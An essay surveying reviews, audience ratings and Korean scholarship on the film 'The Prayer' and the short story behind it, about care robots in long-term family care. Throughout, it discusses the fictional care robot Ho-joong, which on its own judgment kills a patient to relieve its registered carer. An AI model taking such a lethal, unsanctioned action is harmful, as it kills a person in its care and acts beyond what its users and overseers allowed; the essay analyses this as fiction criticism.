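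Asian Movie Pulse calls the film a "haunting tale on class warfare". Its reviewer sees a clear divide between the rich, who can buy robots, and everyone else, who must manage without or struggle with the payments. This reading fits Jung-gil, who dies beside a cheap robot, but it fits Jung-in less well, because she is hardly rich and her company is close to bankruptcy. She can afford a robot that worries about her, and that worry leads it to kill her mother. Windows on Worlds argues more modestly that both women doubt whether such a life is worth living but have very different options because of what they can afford.

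Asian Movie Pulse's reviewer also found the film "depressingly bleak and rather joyless", and disliked how characters discuss a patient's death with blank faces, as if chatting with friends. The site still ranked it fifth among the Korean films of 2021, one place behind *Escape from Mogadishu*, the most-watched Korean film of that year. Its entry in the ranking, credited to Don Anelli, reprints the review's paragraph on technology but omits the complaints about gloom.

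### Is the robot more humane than the people?

For Dramabeans, the real question is "who is more humane", the human or the robot, and it leaves that open. To one commenter there, all the people seemed cold and trapped in their roles, and only the robot acted "with her heart". Kim Sun-young likewise describes a care robot "more human than humans" and traces the theme to *Frankenstein*, asking how people should treat a creature they made for their own convenience that turns out to have a mind.

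The word "humane" may conflate having strong feelings with treating people well. Ho-joong could have stronger feelings than anyone else in the hospital and still treat people worse, and she is the only character who succeeds in killing a patient. Some viewers also doubted that her feelings were real. A reviewer on MyDramaList found it frightening that people could be fooled by "so-called 'emotions'" that come from a malfunction. Another asked whether Ho-joong was suffering a logic failure or an emotional awakening, and whether she had learned to lie even to herself. A Dramabeans commenter saw hints that Jung-in returned the robot's love, though Windows on Worlds describes the attachment as a fixation on Ho-joong's side.

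The festival write-ups focus on the robot's inner life. The New York Asian Film Festival asked in 2020 whether a robot facing a critical decision can experience "the anxiety of choice". In the Seats asked in *NYAFF 2021* (2021) whether a robot can have a soul, and compared the film to *Blade Runner* for both its look and its questions about artificial beings.

In CineFiles Reviews' *NYAFF 2021 Movie Reviews* (2021), Alex Brannan starts from the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. He thinks a film about loopholes in this law is fairly conventional. He also finds the story of the couple next door too tangential, as though two short films with the same idea had been pressed together.

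Brannan starts from Asimov's law, which suggests a defence of the second story. The law has two halves, and each robot breaks a different one. Jung-gil's robot lets a woman die by doing nothing, and Ho-joong kills a woman. Without the neighbour, the film would show only the danger of a robot that does too much. Brannan could still be right that the feature spends too long on the second story.

### Verdicts and scores

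Brannan gave the film a C+. He found it compelling only in the last 20 minutes and thought the gloom made it hard to wait that long. *The Prayer (2020)* gave it three stars out of four and called it "a fairly modest genre piece" that does its job. That reviewer thought the technical side no better than an average television episode and Sabina's role rather functional, but admired Lee Yoo-young's double performance and kept discussing the story with a friend afterwards. In the Seats warned that the start is slow enough to make some people stop watching, but thought that would be a mistake and suggested that the film might be one of the festival's stand-outs.

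Nearly everyone praises Lee. A Dramabeans commenter who noticed how many of the cast were women found that Lee, Ye Soo-jung and Moon Sook had all been in the director's previous film, *Herstory*, about women the Japanese army had forced into sexual slavery.

Opinions of the last act differ. Brannan thought the film only became engaging at that point, but one MyDramaList reviewer thought it "almost lost it", with too much shock in the second half. This reviewer guessed that the message was that technology cannot replace people. A second reviewer gave the episode 9 out of 10 but was unsure what they had just watched, and a third loved the ending but did not understand it.

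One commenter on Dramabeans was still trying to work out the film's message. Religious overtones would normally have put this viewer off, and sometimes did, but they made sense to the commenter in a story that sets simple rules such as "thou shalt not kill" against the complications of long-term care, chronic pain and family duty. Another commenter was surprised that a story with so many changes of viewpoint ended with the nun's. Several thought the last scene was stunning.

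Audience scores vary considerably between sites. On 7 August 2026 the episode had 7.5 out of 10 from 809 users on MyDramaList, where it ranked 6,896th. The five users who had written reviews gave it an average of 8.8. AsianWiki showed 92 out of 100 from 51 votes on 6 June 2026. The feature-length cut scored lower. On 19 June 2026 the listing site FlickList showed an IMDb score of 6.6, with no vote count, and another score of 6.3 from six votes. The longer cut may be weaker, or the gap may reflect who votes, since people who rate single episodes on a Korean drama site probably already like such dramas. None of the reviews or listings mentions an award.

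### Scholars on the short story

There seems to be little or no academic work on the film. Research in English on fictional robot carers has used better-known examples. In *Recognition, Collaboration and Community* (2021), Yugin Teo compares the films *Robot & Frank* and *Big Hero 6* with the television series *Humans*. Teo considers the fear that robots will replace professional carers, whereas the robots in *The Prayer* mostly stand in for relatives.

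Korean literary scholars have written about Kim Hye-jin's short story rather than the film. An's 2022 article, which never mentions the film, discusses six recent stories by Korean women in which almost everything has changed except care. In one, by Oh Jeong-yeon, a woman moving from Mars to Earth gets stuck on a nursery application because it requires a second guardian. In another, by Lee Kyung, a new mother makes friends with a talking bottle steriliser that looks to her like the actor Alexander Skarsgård, but somebody still has to wash the bottles and mix the milk. An calls this the "familiar future" of care. She thinks the writers are pessimistic on purpose, because readers are too ready to believe that technology will solve the problem.

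An argues that guardians need care too, and that machines cannot fix an unjust division of care. The work falls mostly on women, or on whichever relative cannot get out of it. Families with enough money pass the work on to paid carers, most of them migrant women, and a robot is another way to pass it on. As long as society undervalues the work, a robot is a private convenience for those who can afford one. An wants people to treat care as something citizens owe one another, and to reconsider who receives it and who provides it.

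Another of Oh's stories, "Southern Cross", resembles Ho-joong's case in that patients suffer because their carers are exhausted. Humanoids on a retirement planet look after people with dementia and keep breaking down under the strain. The managers cannot easily replace them, because a robot needs a long time to get used to one person. They decide to develop a way of adjusting the old people's moods and memories to lighten the robots' work.

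An's evidence comes from fiction, where writers choose the endings, so it cannot show that real care robots will fail. Min's film is also a problem for An's argument, because Ho-joong does look after the carer. When Jung-in registers as a care target, she gets some of the attention An thinks guardians lack, and it ends in her mother's death. An could reply that Jung-in needed other people and instead got a manufacturer's optional feature.

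Lee Haeng-mi, who found the "ethical vacuum" in Kim's story, is more hopeful about robots in general. Her 2025 article compares Kim's story, which it treats as a warning, with Yoon Lee-hyung's "Danny" and Lee Kyung's "In the Name of Wittgenstein". In those two stories, people and robots become important to each other through time spent in care, although they never fully understand each other. Lee draws on the theorist Katherine Hayles, who uses the term "cognitive assemblage" for a network of people and machines that process information and act together. On this view, whether Ho-joong truly loves Jung-in would matter less than why no doctor, relative or engineer had any part in the robot's decision.

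The care robots Korea is developing in 2026 are much simpler than Ho-joong. On 16 September, the National Rehabilitation Center held a forum in Seoul on a government programme involving the health and industry ministries. Lee Sang-hyuk (2026), in *일상으로 들어오는 돌봄로봇…'2026 돌봄로봇 네트워크 포럼'*, lists the technologies on show. Some move people around indoors, transfer them or turn them over, and others help them use the toilet, bathe and eat. There were also systems for preventing bedsores, for communication and for monitoring, as well as soft wearable robots.

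An's objection applies to these machines only in part. The old woman in Kim's story has a bad knee, and she would be much better off if a machine lifted and bathed her husband, even if it never spoke to her and did nothing about her bills or her guilt. In *The Ethics of Care in Social Care Robots*, Kim Junhewk (2026) reviews 16 articles published since 2020 and concludes, much as An does, that social care robots should support the relationships patients already have, and should not be treated as a way to cut costs or replace workers. That advice may be hard to follow in a country that is developing care robots partly because it is short of carers.
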